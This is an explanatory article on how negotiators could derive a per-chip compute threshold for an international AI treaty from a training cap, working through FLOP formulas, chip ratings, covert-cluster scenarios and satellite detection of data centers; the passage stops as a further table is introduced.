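# Deriving a per-chip coverage threshold from a treaty cap on training compute

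## Why a cap on training compute needs a rule about chips

A per-chip threshold is the speed at or above which a computer chip falls under a treaty on artificial intelligence, so that its owner must declare it and inspectors keep track of it. The drafters of such a treaty regulate chips in order to limit training, the costly process that produces a new AI model. They usually write the limit as a training cap, which is the largest amount of computation that anyone may use to train one model. Because the cap is a total amount of computation and the threshold is a speed, deriving one from the other takes a little arithmetic and a good deal of guesswork about what a cheat could hide.

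### Counting operations

Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. Each adjustment costs multiplications and additions on numbers with a fractional part. Engineers call these floating-point operations, or FLOP, and training compute is the count of them over the whole run. For an ordinary language model the count comes to roughly

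C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, explains the six. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, costs twice as much, so four more. Some models switch on only a fraction of their parameters for any given token, and for those P should include only the active ones.

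The European Commission (2025) applies the formula in its guidance to developers under the EU's AI Act. One of its examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A model trained on the same number of tokens would need about 50 billion parameters to reach 10^24 FLOP.

The other way to estimate the total is to multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their rated speed, and their utilization, which is the share of that speed that went into useful training arithmetic. Epoch AI does this for ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained for roughly 2,500 chip-days on NVIDIA's V100. At 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilization of 30%, the run took about 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. This method matters more for a treaty because an inspector may know something about a suspect's chips without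 knowing anything about the model.

Neither method is exact. The Commission accepts an error of 30% from developers estimating their own runs, and Epoch AI allows a factor of three either way even on the outside estimates it labels "confident". *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, also finds no agreed standard for what to count. It reports that most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a broad mass of data, while the EU adds later fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data.

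The same article compares the computation a run uses to the distance a car travels, and a chip's performance, in operations per second (FLOP/s), to the car's speed. The two are easy to confuse because chip makers give speeds in "TFLOPS", trillions of operations per second, where only the final S marks the figure as a rate. Confusing them would undermine a treaty, because slow chips can perform a huge number of operations if they run for long enough or if there are enough of them. The H100, an NVIDIA data-center chip that the field usually uses as its reference point, has a rated speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s. Running constantly at that speed, one H100 would need 32 years to perform 10^24 operations, and a thousand would need twelve days.

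### What inspectors can and cannot count

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. Its paper *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the drafters' reason for capping FLOP, even though what people fear is a model's capabilities. Developers can estimate the FLOP before they start training, but they learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then it may be too late.

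Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a procedure they call compute accounting, which checks that a data center hasn't carried out a forbidden training run. The data center keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors test the register, for instance by re-running a sample of the declared work. The operator then subtracts the verified work from everything the chips could have done, and shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. This doesn't work for chips that inspectors don't know about, because there is no total to subtract from. A state that trains a model in secret won't volunteer its logs, and it can hide the model too.

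Scher and Thiergart would first locate the chips, then exclude facilities too weak to matter, and only then check what the remaining ones are doing. MIRI acknowledges that outsiders can verify a training total because they can monitor chips, and that covert clusters (groups of undeclared chips that work together on one prohibited run) remain a problem however carefully negotiators choose the FLOP limits. Without a rule about chips, a cap would bind only the parties that had already decided to comply.

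### A worked example of a treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by MIRI's technical governance team, is the fullest public attempt to write such a treaty. It sets out an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China, article by article, with commentary. The team describes its numbers as best guesses.

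The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, including any model from before the agreement. This limit is lower because developers have publicly released the parameters of many strong models. Those files cannot be recalled, so the limit is meant to stop anyone from building much on them.

A developer may train a new model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under supervision. It must submit its code, data and an estimate of the total compute beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. Training below 10^22 FLOP needs no permission. The Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter example would fall in the supervised band, and ImageGPT just under it. The ban would have covered two well-known models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which Scher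 and colleagues put at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP respectively.

For hardware, the draft defines a covered chip cluster as any linked set of chips with a combined speed above 16 H100-equivalents. At that threshold, a run to 10^24 FLOP would take about two years. A cluster can also qualify by the size of its memory. Chips count as linked if they are in the same place, if the connections between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work jointly on a task. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building are enough to qualify.

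Within 120 days of the agreement's start, governments would have to move every such cluster into declared facilities and hand over a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and approval. New chips would be monitored from the factory until they are installed in a declared cluster.

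The draft treaty's definition of an AI chip covers circuits designed primarily for AI and may also include hardware that people can repurpose. An annex would have to be more precise, according to a note in the draft. In the commentary, Scher and colleagues write that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and that they'd rather not rely on one. Instead, the treaty covers any cluster of chips that can train or run AI models and is fast enough in total, however the chips are labeled.

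This is a sensible solution for chips that are already installed. It works much less well for chips leaving the factory, because they aren't yet part of a cluster and an inspector has to decide whether a particular product goes on the list. The commentary suggests that inspectors could recognize today's AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. Those features describe the current market fairly well but make a rather weak legal test.

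The draft suggests that governments make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above 1 H100-equivalent, since private buyers might assemble a cluster from loose chips. This is the closest it comes to setting a number for small quantities. It is unclear whether the threshold applies to the speed of each chip or to the size of the order. If it applies to the order, eight V100s sold on one invoice would just exceed it, but the same chips sold on eight separate invoices would not. Taken literally, the wording also excludes the sale of a single H100, which is surely unintended. Scher and colleagues considered registering and tracking all such chips and sales but decided against it, partly because they expect few loose chips to remain unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the clusters.

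### Lines on runs, clusters and chips

A treaty of this kind can therefore set three different thresholds, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating them as versions of one rule.

A threshold for a training run is a number of FLOP. It is the type of threshold most directly tied to the danger, and the one lawmakers have used most often. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (since revoked), the EU's AI Act and a California bill that the governor vetoed all included one. To apply it, someone has to know what the computers were doing.

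A cluster threshold is set in total FLOP/s across linked chips. An inspector can apply it without seeing any software, but must know which machines belong to the same cluster, and the owner can rearrange them. Splitting up a cluster is an obvious way to evade the definition, so the draft forbids splitting for that purpose.

A per-chip threshold is also set in FLOP/s, but a chip's FLOP/s is a fixed property of the product, which inspectors can read from the specification before the chip has a buyer. The main advantage of a per-chip threshold is therefore that it can be applied at the factory, at customs and at the point of sale, where the supply chain is narrow. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabrication plants that matter for AI chips, whereas the world has hundreds or thousands of medium and large data centers, and non-AI work accounted for more than 80% of data-center power when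 they wrote. Inspecting all those data centers would mean visiting many that have no AI chips, including some that run governments' classified networks. US export officials already use a similar measure. The BIS's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available*, a notice from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, requires exporters who use that process to state each item's processing performance.

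A per-chip threshold doesn't account for how many chips someone has. It treats one fast chip in a university laboratory the same as one of ten thousand in a bunker, and it ignores chips just below the threshold no matter how many sit in the same hall. The cluster threshold would cover that hall, but only if someone finds it, and nobody will have tracked its chips from the factory. Whoever sets the per-chip threshold must therefore decide how many uncovered chips a violator might gather and how long they might run, then pick a speed low enough that those chips still can't reach the cap.

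### Measuring a chip

Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as the computing capacity of one H100 SXM, the faster of the chip's two common versions. That capacity is 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, the format for which chip makers usually quote training speed.

They also express it in total processing performance (TPP), a measure they define as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS means trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step is one multiplication and one addition, hence the 2. The H100 performs 494.5 trillion of these steps, or 989 trillion operations, on 16-bit numbers:

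989 × 16 = 15,824

Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it works on shorter numbers. The H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, at about 1,979 trillion operations per second, but its score is practically the same (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). The draft has more than one version. *Article II* on the If Anyone Builds It website, the site of the book that inspired the proposal, gives the H100's 16-bit speed as a rounded 990 trillion operations per second and its score as 15,840, and has no memory test.

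NVIDIA lists the H100 SXM at 1,979 TFLOPS for 16-bit arithmetic, with an asterisk. According to an earlier datasheet (NVIDIA, 2024), the asterisk means that the figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips zeros arranged in a set pattern, and the speed without sparsity is half as high. The draft's formula specifies non-sparse speeds, so a negotiator who used the listed figure would set a threshold twice as high as intended.

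The speeds below are all non-sparse.

| Chip | Kind | Year | Rated 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA P100 | data-center GPU | 2016 | 21 | 0.02 |
| NVIDIA V100 | data-center GPU | 2017 | 125 | 0.13 |
| NVIDIA A100 | data-center GPU | 2020 | 312 | 0.32 |
| NVIDIA H100 PCIe | data-center GPU | 2022 | 756 | 0.76 |
| NVIDIA H100 SXM | data-center GPU | 2022 | 989 | 1.00 |
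| NVIDIA B200 | data-center GPU | 2024 | 2,250 | 2.3 |
| NVIDIA RTX 4090 | consumer GPU | 2022 | 165 | 0.17 |
| Intel Xeon 8480+ | server CPU | 2023 | about 115 | 0.12 |

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, does many simple calculations at once, which suits AI training. A CPU is the general-purpose processor that runs the rest of a computer. The ratings given here are illustrative, rounded from the makers' figures, and a treaty annex would have to set each one. The European Commission, for instance, rounds the A100's rating down to 300.

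The RTX 4090, a gaming card, reaches 165 teraFLOP/s when it adds up its results at 32-bit precision, as training normally requires, and about 330 when it adds them up at 16 bits. Unless the rule specifies which rating counts, parties could disagree by a factor of two about the speed of one of the most popular fast chips in private hands.

The Xeon figure is calculated by multiplying 56 cores by 1,024 operations per core per clock cycle and 2 billion cycles per second. It is that high because Intel built matrix-multiplying circuits into the processor. A server CPU without them would manage perhaps a tenth as much. Makers rate server CPUs for export using other measures. For example, AMD (2026) publishes an "Adjusted Peak Performance" for its EPYC line, but the formula is of little use for estimating 16-bit training performance.

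By rated speed alone, 127 V100s, 96 RTX 4090s or eight B200s in one room would count as a covered cluster under the draft. The fastest chip in the table is about a hundred times as fast as the slowest, but a chip's intended use is not a reliable guide to its speed. A gaming card and an office-grade server processor are both about as fast as a V100, which NVIDIA built for AI. A per-chip threshold of 500 trillion FLOP/s would cover only the H100s and the B200. A threshold of 100 trillion would cover every chip in the table except the P100, which would bring many gamers and web hosts under the rule.

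## The calculation from training cap to weakest covered chip

Negotiators have to calculate the per-chip threshold from the training cap, using a formula with four other inputs. Thresholds of 500 trillion and 100 trillion FLOP/s cover very different sets of chips, and negotiators can't choose between them based on the chips alone.

### The formula

The derivation starts from the same multiplication that Epoch AI used for ImageGPT. A chip with a rated speed of r FLOP/s that runs for T seconds at utilization u performs r × T × u useful operations. A covert cluster of N identical chips would do N times as much if the chips could work independently. In practice they have to exchange results, and this takes longer the more chips there are and the farther apart they sit. The scaling efficiency, e, is the share of useful work that remains. The cluster's total is then

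N × r × T × u × e

To find the slowest chip that could reach a cap of C operations, set this total equal to C and solve for r:

r = C / (N × T × u × e)

Suppose a treaty covers every chip with a rated speed of r or more. Any uncovered chip is slower than r, so N of them running for T seconds perform less computation than the cap allows. This also holds for a mixture of uncovered chips, since their combined speed is still less than N × r.

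Published utilization figures often come from large clusters, so they already include some of the loss that e describes. If u comes from such a figure, e should stay at 1 unless the covert cluster would be worse connected than the one measured.

The other is N, which should be the number of uncovered chips that someone could gather without attracting attention, because the formula assumes that the violator uses only uncovered chips. A state that hid 10,000 H100s from a treaty covering the H100 would have defeated the treaty's tracking, and no choice of r would have stopped it. The formula treats N as fixed, but N depends on where the threshold falls. Nobody keeps a register of gaming cards, for example, and a buyer could presumably collect more of them than of data-center chips. After finding r, a careful user would check whether N is still believable for the chips just below it.

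*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the growth of training compute, estimates that the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022 had about 24,000 A100s with a combined speed of 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, that cluster would take about 80 days to reach 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the usual estimate for the run. A treaty that capped training at 2 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore have to cover the A100 and everything faster if its drafters were worried about a covert cluster of 24,000 chips running for 80 days.

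### One covert cluster, several caps

This illustrative example assumes a covert cluster of 10,000 chips that trains for 180 days at 40% utilization and loses nothing to coordination. The chip count reflects an estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) that hidden facilities become much harder to detect below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents.

There are 15,552,000 seconds in 180 days. Multiplying by 10,000 chips and by 0.4 gives about 62 billion useful chip-seconds, and this is all the computing time the violator has. For a cap of 10^24 FLOP,

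r = 10^24 / (6.22 × 10^10) ≈ 1.61 × 10^13 FLOP/s

or about 16 trillion. The number of chip-seconds doesn't depend on the cap, so a cap ten times as high gives a threshold ten times as high.

| Training cap (FLOP) | Per-chip threshold (trillion FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | Slowest listed chip that the threshold covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 1.6 | 0.0016 | P100, with a wide margin |
| 10^24 | 16 | 0.016 | P100 (21 trillion) |
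| 10^25 | 161 | 0.16 | RTX 4090 (165 trillion) |
| 10^26 | 1,608 | 1.6 | B200 (2,250 trillion) |
| 10^27 | 16,075 | 16 | none |

With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the treaty would have to cover the RTX 4090 gaming card, the Xeon server processor, and the P100, which few people would now choose for training. An ordinary server processor without matrix-multiplying circuits, at perhaps 11 trillion FLOP/s, would fall just below the threshold.

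A cap of 10^25 puts the threshold between the V100 and the RTX 4090, in a crowded part of the market. The RTX 4090 exceeds the threshold by less than 3%. If the drafters assumed a run of 175 days instead of 180, the threshold would rise to slightly over 165 trillion and the RTX 4090 would no longer be covered. If they assumed 232 days, the threshold would fall to just under 125 trillion and the V100 would be covered too. Nobody can forecast a secret project's schedule to within a week, so negotiators shouldn't let the formula alone decide the status of a chip this close to the threshold.

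With a cap of 10^26 operations, the rule would not cover even the H100. Ten thousand H100s running for 180 days at 40% utilization perform about 6.2 × 10^25 operations, below the cap. The same chips would exceed a cap of 10^24 in three days.

The table includes its highest cap because people have proposed it. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which limit total training compute. The limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Over that range, the per-chip threshold rises from the speed of a chip that data centers are throwing away to about seven times the speed of a B200. Two governments that agree about what a violator might hide could therefore still set thresholds that differ by a factor of a thousand if they choose different caps.

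The same covert cluster could be used to reach the lowest cap, the post-training limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, instead of the main one. To protect the lower limit, the drafters would have to reduce the threshold to 1.6 trillion FLOP/s, about a seventh of the speed of the ordinary server processor, and the treaty would then require a large part of the world's computers to be registered. If they leave the threshold at 16 trillion FLOP/s, 10,000 chips just below it could reach the post-training limit in 18 days.

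The lower limit is still useful because it binds everyone whose chips inspectors can see. But no per-chip threshold that anyone would accept could stop a violator with 10,000 uncovered chips from exceeding the limit in six months.

### Solving for the number of chips

The formula contains five quantities besides r, and anyone who fixes all but one can solve for the last. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, published a version that solves for the number of chips. Shavit's proposal is a system for checking rules on large training runs, in which each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model it is training and inspectors examine a random sample of chips. To decide how many chips to sample, an inspector has to know how many a forbidden run would involve. For a run of H operations, on chips that each perform a operations per day, over T days, the minimum is

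H / (a × T)

This is the same relation with u and e both set to 1. Shavit assumes that training spreads perfectly across chips and uses all of their rated speed, and calls this assumption conservative. It is conservative for an inspector because a violator who wastes nothing needs fewer chips, and a run on fewer chips is harder to catch by sampling.

Shavit applies the formula to three real language models and three projections, using 10^15 operations per second for the H100. The real models are GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020), Chinchilla (Google, 2022) and PaLM (Google, 2022). The projections are for larger models trained with Chinchilla's recipe. The last column below adds the effect of 40% utilization.

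| Training run | FLOP | H100s to finish in a year at full speed | The same at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 10 | 25 |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10^23 | 19 | 46 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 82 | 203 |
| Chinchilla recipe, 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 785 |
| Chinchilla recipe, 1 trillion parameters | 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 10,100 |
| Chinchilla recipe, 10 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10^28 | 412,000 | 1.03 million |

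The small chip counts at the top of the table are worrying. Ten H100s, or 25 on a less generous assumption, fit in a few servers and could repeat GPT-3's 2020 training run in a year. For an owner with 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that inspectors would need to make about 24,300 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a GPT-3-sized run within 30 days of its end. For the run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, they would need to make about 60.

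Shavit finds that using fewer chips for longer raises a violator's chance of evasion by less than 5%, because inspectors return every month or so and each chip faces more inspections over a longer run. This result holds only for chips on the inspectors' list. Unregistered chips in a covert cluster face no repeat inspections, so doubling the duration of the run halves the speed that each chip needs.

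The proposal relies on tracking the supply chain so that no one can build up a secret stock, and it applies only to specialized data-center chips. Shavit accepts a cost for this. Many chips sold before any agreement will never come under monitoring, and together with consumer hardware they set a minimum size for the training runs that the system can reliably detect. Solving the formula for C gives that minimum. If a violator could gather 10,000 old V100s and run them for 180 days at 40% utilization, it could perform

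10,000 × (125 × 10^12) × 15,552,000 × 0.4 ≈ 7.8 × 10^24

operations. As long as such a stock is at large, a treaty can announce a cap of 10^24 but can't assure its members that everyone is keeping to it.

### Where the 16-H100 limit comes from

Scher and colleagues solve for duration. Their draft agreement doesn't set a per-chip speed and a number of chips separately. It limits the total speed of an unmonitored cluster to 16 H100-equivalents, and then they ask how long a cluster of that size would need to reach the caps. The commentary assumes 8-bit arithmetic, in which the H100 is twice as fast, and 50% utilization, and describes these values as "realistic but optimistic". The cluster's useful speed is then

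16 × (1,979 × 10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

At that speed, a training run reaches the supervised band at 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and the ban at 10^24 in about two years.

The 8-bit assumption matters because the draft rates clusters by their 16-bit speed but counts each 8-bit operation in full. A developer counts either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A cluster at the limit can therefore accumulate operations toward the cap at twice its rated speed by training in 8-bit arithmetic. Half of the H100's 8-bit speed equals its full 16-bit speed, so the assumed 50% utilization is equivalent to 100% utilization at the speed rated in the treaty. If the cluster trained in 16-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization, the two years would become four.

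The same mistake is possible in the per-chip formula. If negotiators state r as a 16-bit rating, they also need to state u relative to that rating. For a chip that can train twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, the correct u may be 0.8 rather than the 0.4 they had written.

Scher and colleagues also had two practical reasons for choosing the number 16. They wanted a limit that ordinary people wouldn't cross by accident, and 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. They also wanted governments to have some chance of enforcing it. In their view, finding a data center with 10,000 chips is probably easy and finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult, so an even lower limit would be hard to enforce. The run times are a check that the limit and the caps are compatible. According to the commentary, the limit might have to come down to 8 H100-equivalents, which would double both run times.

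In its paper on the FLOP limits, MIRI calls a 730-day run unprecedentedly long and suggests that someone might detect it, but acknowledges that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". MIRI observes that higher caps would be easier to police, because 100,000 chips working toward 10^26 FLOP are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips working toward 10^24. Both runs would take about a month at 40% utilization, so only the number of chips makes the larger one easier to notice. MIRI chose not to weigh this consideration heavily when setting the caps.

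When the drafters presented the agreement online, a reader objected that 16 H100s seemed a bit too low. The reader calculated that 16 H100s at 50% utilization would need 1,981 years to match one of the largest existing training runs, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Since models of that size had not yet caused a catastrophe, the reader thought it would be enough if an unmonitored cluster took about 50 years to match one. Allowing for a tenfold improvement in algorithms, this gave a limit of about 64 H100s. One of the drafters replied that the difference between 10^24 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP largely explained the disagreement, and suggested using the 8-bit speed. Someone pointed out in another comment that algorithms had improved more than tenfold over the past 50 years.

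The reply is right about the cap but leaves out the duration. After the allowance for better algorithms, the reader was guarding a total of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, 50 times the draft's cap. The reader also wanted the run to take 50 years, and the draft settles for two, which makes a factor of 25 in the opposite direction. The choice of 16-bit over 8-bit arithmetic adds a factor of two:

(50 / 25) × 2 = 4

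and 64 is four times 16. The two sides looked fairly close only because two much larger disagreements nearly canceled out. Had the reader accepted the draft's cap and the 8-bit speed but kept the 50-year standard, the limit would have been less than a single H100. Had the drafters accepted the reader's total and kept their two years, they would have arrived at 800.

One comment in the exchange also said that the largest current models couldn't be trained on 16 H100s at all, because they need more memory than the chips have. The formula doesn't include memory, so the FLOP/s threshold it produces doesn't account for this limit.

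### Run times implied by other rules

Several other proposals pair a limit on training compute with a limit on cluster speed. Dividing the first by the second gives the shortest time in which a cluster at the speed limit could complete a run at the training limit, assuming full utilization. At 40% utilization, the run would take two and a half times as long.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had such a pair. According to *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an article by the law firm Fenwick, the order's reporting rules applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to single data centers with fast internal networks and a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a data center would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, used the same figures. The order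 gives no calculation connecting the two numbers, and there was little need for one, since the order required companies to report and didn't forbid anything.

The two numbers still left a gap. Fenwick points out that under one provision, a model over 10^26 operations counted only if the developer trained it in a data center over the speed limit. A data center with 90,000 H100s would have been below that limit, at about 8.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and could have completed a run of 10^26 operations in 13 days at full speed without triggering the provision. A developer could also have spread the work over several sites, and Fenwick mentions research at Google and elsewhere that is making this more practical.

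*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building AI with general abilities beyond those of humans, proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP on training and one of 10^20 FLOP/s on speed. The speed cap applies to running a finished model and is meant to stop an AI system from thinking too fast. It doesn't limit the size of a training cluster, so dividing the training cap by the speed cap, which gives 116 days, is misleading.

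Aguirre's reporting levels, 10^25 FLOP and 10^18 FLOP/s, have the same ratio and fit the purpose better. In the essay's example of how governments might carry out the plan, any closely connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s needs regular permission from a remote supervisor to keep computing. Aguirre did compare these two figures, noting in a footnote that such a cluster would need several months to reach the training figure. The same footnote equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 B200s. The H100 count matches that chip's 16-bit rating, but at the B200's 16-bit rating of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s it would take about 440 B200s, so the B200 count must be based on a faster, lower-precision rating. An official who applied both conversions would treat equal amounts of 16-bit computing power differently depending on the chip.

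*A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, implies the longest training run of the proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten list its limits as 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP/s for speed, with licensing from 10^25 FLOP and 10^17 FLOP/s. Dividing FLOP by FLOP/s gives 10^8 seconds for both pairs, a little over three years. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the proposals' limits but don't calculate run times for any of them.

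| Rule | Training limit (FLOP) | Speed limit (FLOP/s) | Shortest run at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, reporting | 10^26 | 10^20 | 11.6 days |
| Aguirre, reporting | 10^25 | 10^18 | 116 days |
| Aguirre, caps | 10^27 | 10^20 (for running a model) | 116 days |
| *A Narrow Path*, licensing | 10^25 | 10^17 | 3.2 years |
| *A Narrow Path*, caps | 10^27 | 10^19 | 3.2 years |
| Scher and colleagues, supervision | 10^22 | 1.58 × 10^16 | 7.3 days |
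| Scher and colleagues, ban | 10^24 | 1.58 × 10^16 | 2.0 years |

Comparing the rows directly would be unfair to some proposals because their speed limits serve different purposes. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, clusters below the speed limit are not routinely monitored, and such a cluster would need two years to break the ban. In *A Narrow Path*, the three years for the caps apply to a cluster a hundred times as fast as the level at which licensing begins, so a regulator should already be watching it.

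The proposals can be compared like for like by dividing each one's training cap by the computing speed at which oversight of clusters starts. This gives two years for Scher and colleagues, about 32 years for Aguirre (10^27 / 10^18) and about 317 years for *A Narrow Path* (10^27 / 10^17). Most of the apparent safety advantage of the latter two comes from their caps, which allow a thousand times as much training. Yet their unmonitored clusters could be larger, at about 1,000 H100s in Aguirre's plan and 100 in *A Narrow Path*, compared with 16 for Scher and colleagues.

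These run times don't apply to a violator who exceeds the speed limit without being caught. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s has a rated speed of about 10^19 FLOP/s, more than 600 times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

### Which way is cautious

The threshold r falls if the cap is lower, or if the violator is assumed to have more chips, a longer run, higher utilization or better scaling efficiency. A lower threshold is stricter because it covers more kinds of chips and leaves the violator only slower ones. Cautious negotiators should therefore assume a competent opponent who can gather many chips, keep them running for a long time and write efficient software. A low utilization figure may be prudent for a company that is planning its own training run and doesn't want to miss a deadline, but in a treaty it sets the threshold too high if the violator achieves better utilization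 than assumed.

The worked example meets this standard only in part. Its scaling efficiency of 1 is as strict as possible, since a cluster can't do more than the sum of its chips, but its utilization of 0.4 is lenient. If we assume full utilization, as Shavit does, the threshold for a cap of 10^25 FLOP falls from 161 trillion to 64 trillion FLOP/s, and the V100 and the Xeon are covered.

Negotiators choose the cap, but they have to estimate the other inputs. If a treaty has several caps, they could use the wrong one. The lowest cap that uncovered chips could break determines the strict threshold.

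Cautious choices for several inputs compound, because the formula multiplies the inputs. Suppose one expert doubles the number of chips in the example to be safe, another doubles the duration, and a third doubles the utilization to allow for 8-bit training. Each change is defensible by itself, but together they cut the threshold for a cap of 10^25 FLOP by a factor of eight, to about 20 trillion FLOP/s, low enough that the treaty would have to cover the P100.

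## How many chips could go undetected

In the worked example, the violator had 10,000 chips. That number, N in the formula, depends mostly on what inspectors can detect. If they could reliably find every cluster of more than 1,000 chips, the threshold for a cap of 10^25 FLOP could rise from 161 trillion FLOP/s to 1,608 trillion. If they might miss a cluster of 100,000, the threshold would have to fall to 16 trillion.

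Monitors can follow each chip from the factory to its owner, or they can look for the buildings where chips run. Scher and Thiergart favor following the chips. They cite the narrow supply chain, the difficulty of detecting covert data centers, and improvements in distributed training, which will let many data centers act as one. This is good advice for covered chips, but it doesn't help with N, because nobody follows an uncovered chip from the factory. The size of N therefore depends on how well monitors can find the buildings, and Scher and Thiergart trust that method less.

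Inspectors would also have to keep searching for uncovered chips for as long as the treaty lasted, because factories would go on making them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if a treaty tracks every new chip, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement starts. But their analysis covers only AI accelerators, not gaming cards or CPUs.

### Finding a data center from above

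Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, calls infrared imaging particularly promising for this reason. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group maps large data centers, lists cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations as the features that distinguish them in satellite images.

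These signs become less distinctive as a facility gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100s with about 10 megawatts (MW) of heat. Such a facility fits in about 2,000 square meters, but it needs large water-cooled chillers or a row of cooling towers, which are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a building this small looks unusual. At 1 MW, or about 1,000 H100s, air-cooled chillers are more common, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have them. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container, and their cooling units resemble those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

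The evidence for a limit at 10 MW comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in the available sample and missed every one below. Only four were below 10 MW, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of the 0.5 MW sites was a small university cluster.

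Four misses are weak evidence, because a classifier that finds half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results are as consistent with a limit of 4 MW as with one of 10 MW. In the worked example, lowering the limit from 10,000 chips to 4,000 would raise the threshold for a cap of 10^25 FLOP to about 402 trillion FLOP/s, and the treaty would no longer have to cover the A100.

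Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their number rests on this single analysis. They think it shows that detection is possible at 10 MW, but doesn't establish the smallest facility that could be found. More effort might reveal smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that don't appear in open research.

The number could also be too optimistic. A program that recognizes data centers in images is useful only if monitors have an image of the right place, or can search a whole country without too many false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give a false-alarm rate. If monitors searched a million buildings, even a 1% rate would mean inspectors had to visit about 10,000 buildings that aren't data centers.

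Epoch AI's experience suggests that discovery is the harder part. Its researchers search news, permits and existing databases as well as images, but they expect some data centers to be so obscure that no such source mentions them. In a statement in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, they warn that many sites below 100 MW, which is ten times the classifier's limit, could add up to a significant amount of computing. Their map covered about 15% of the world's AI compute in November 2025. A government should do better, because Epoch AI was mapping the largest sites and cannot demand records.

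Company announcements aren't a reliable substitute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined two sites, Khazna's in Ajman and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and found that the images did not always match what the companies had announced.

Electricity records offer an independent check, but many other businesses use as much power as data centers do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also draw that much around the clock, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of 75 MW. The estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, and millions of commercial customers use about that much power.

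Scher and colleagues reach similar conclusions without citing a test. The table lists their judgments alongside those of Koopmanschap and Barten. In the last column, N is the number on the left, the 180 days and 40% utilization come from the worked example, and the cap is 10^25 FLOP.

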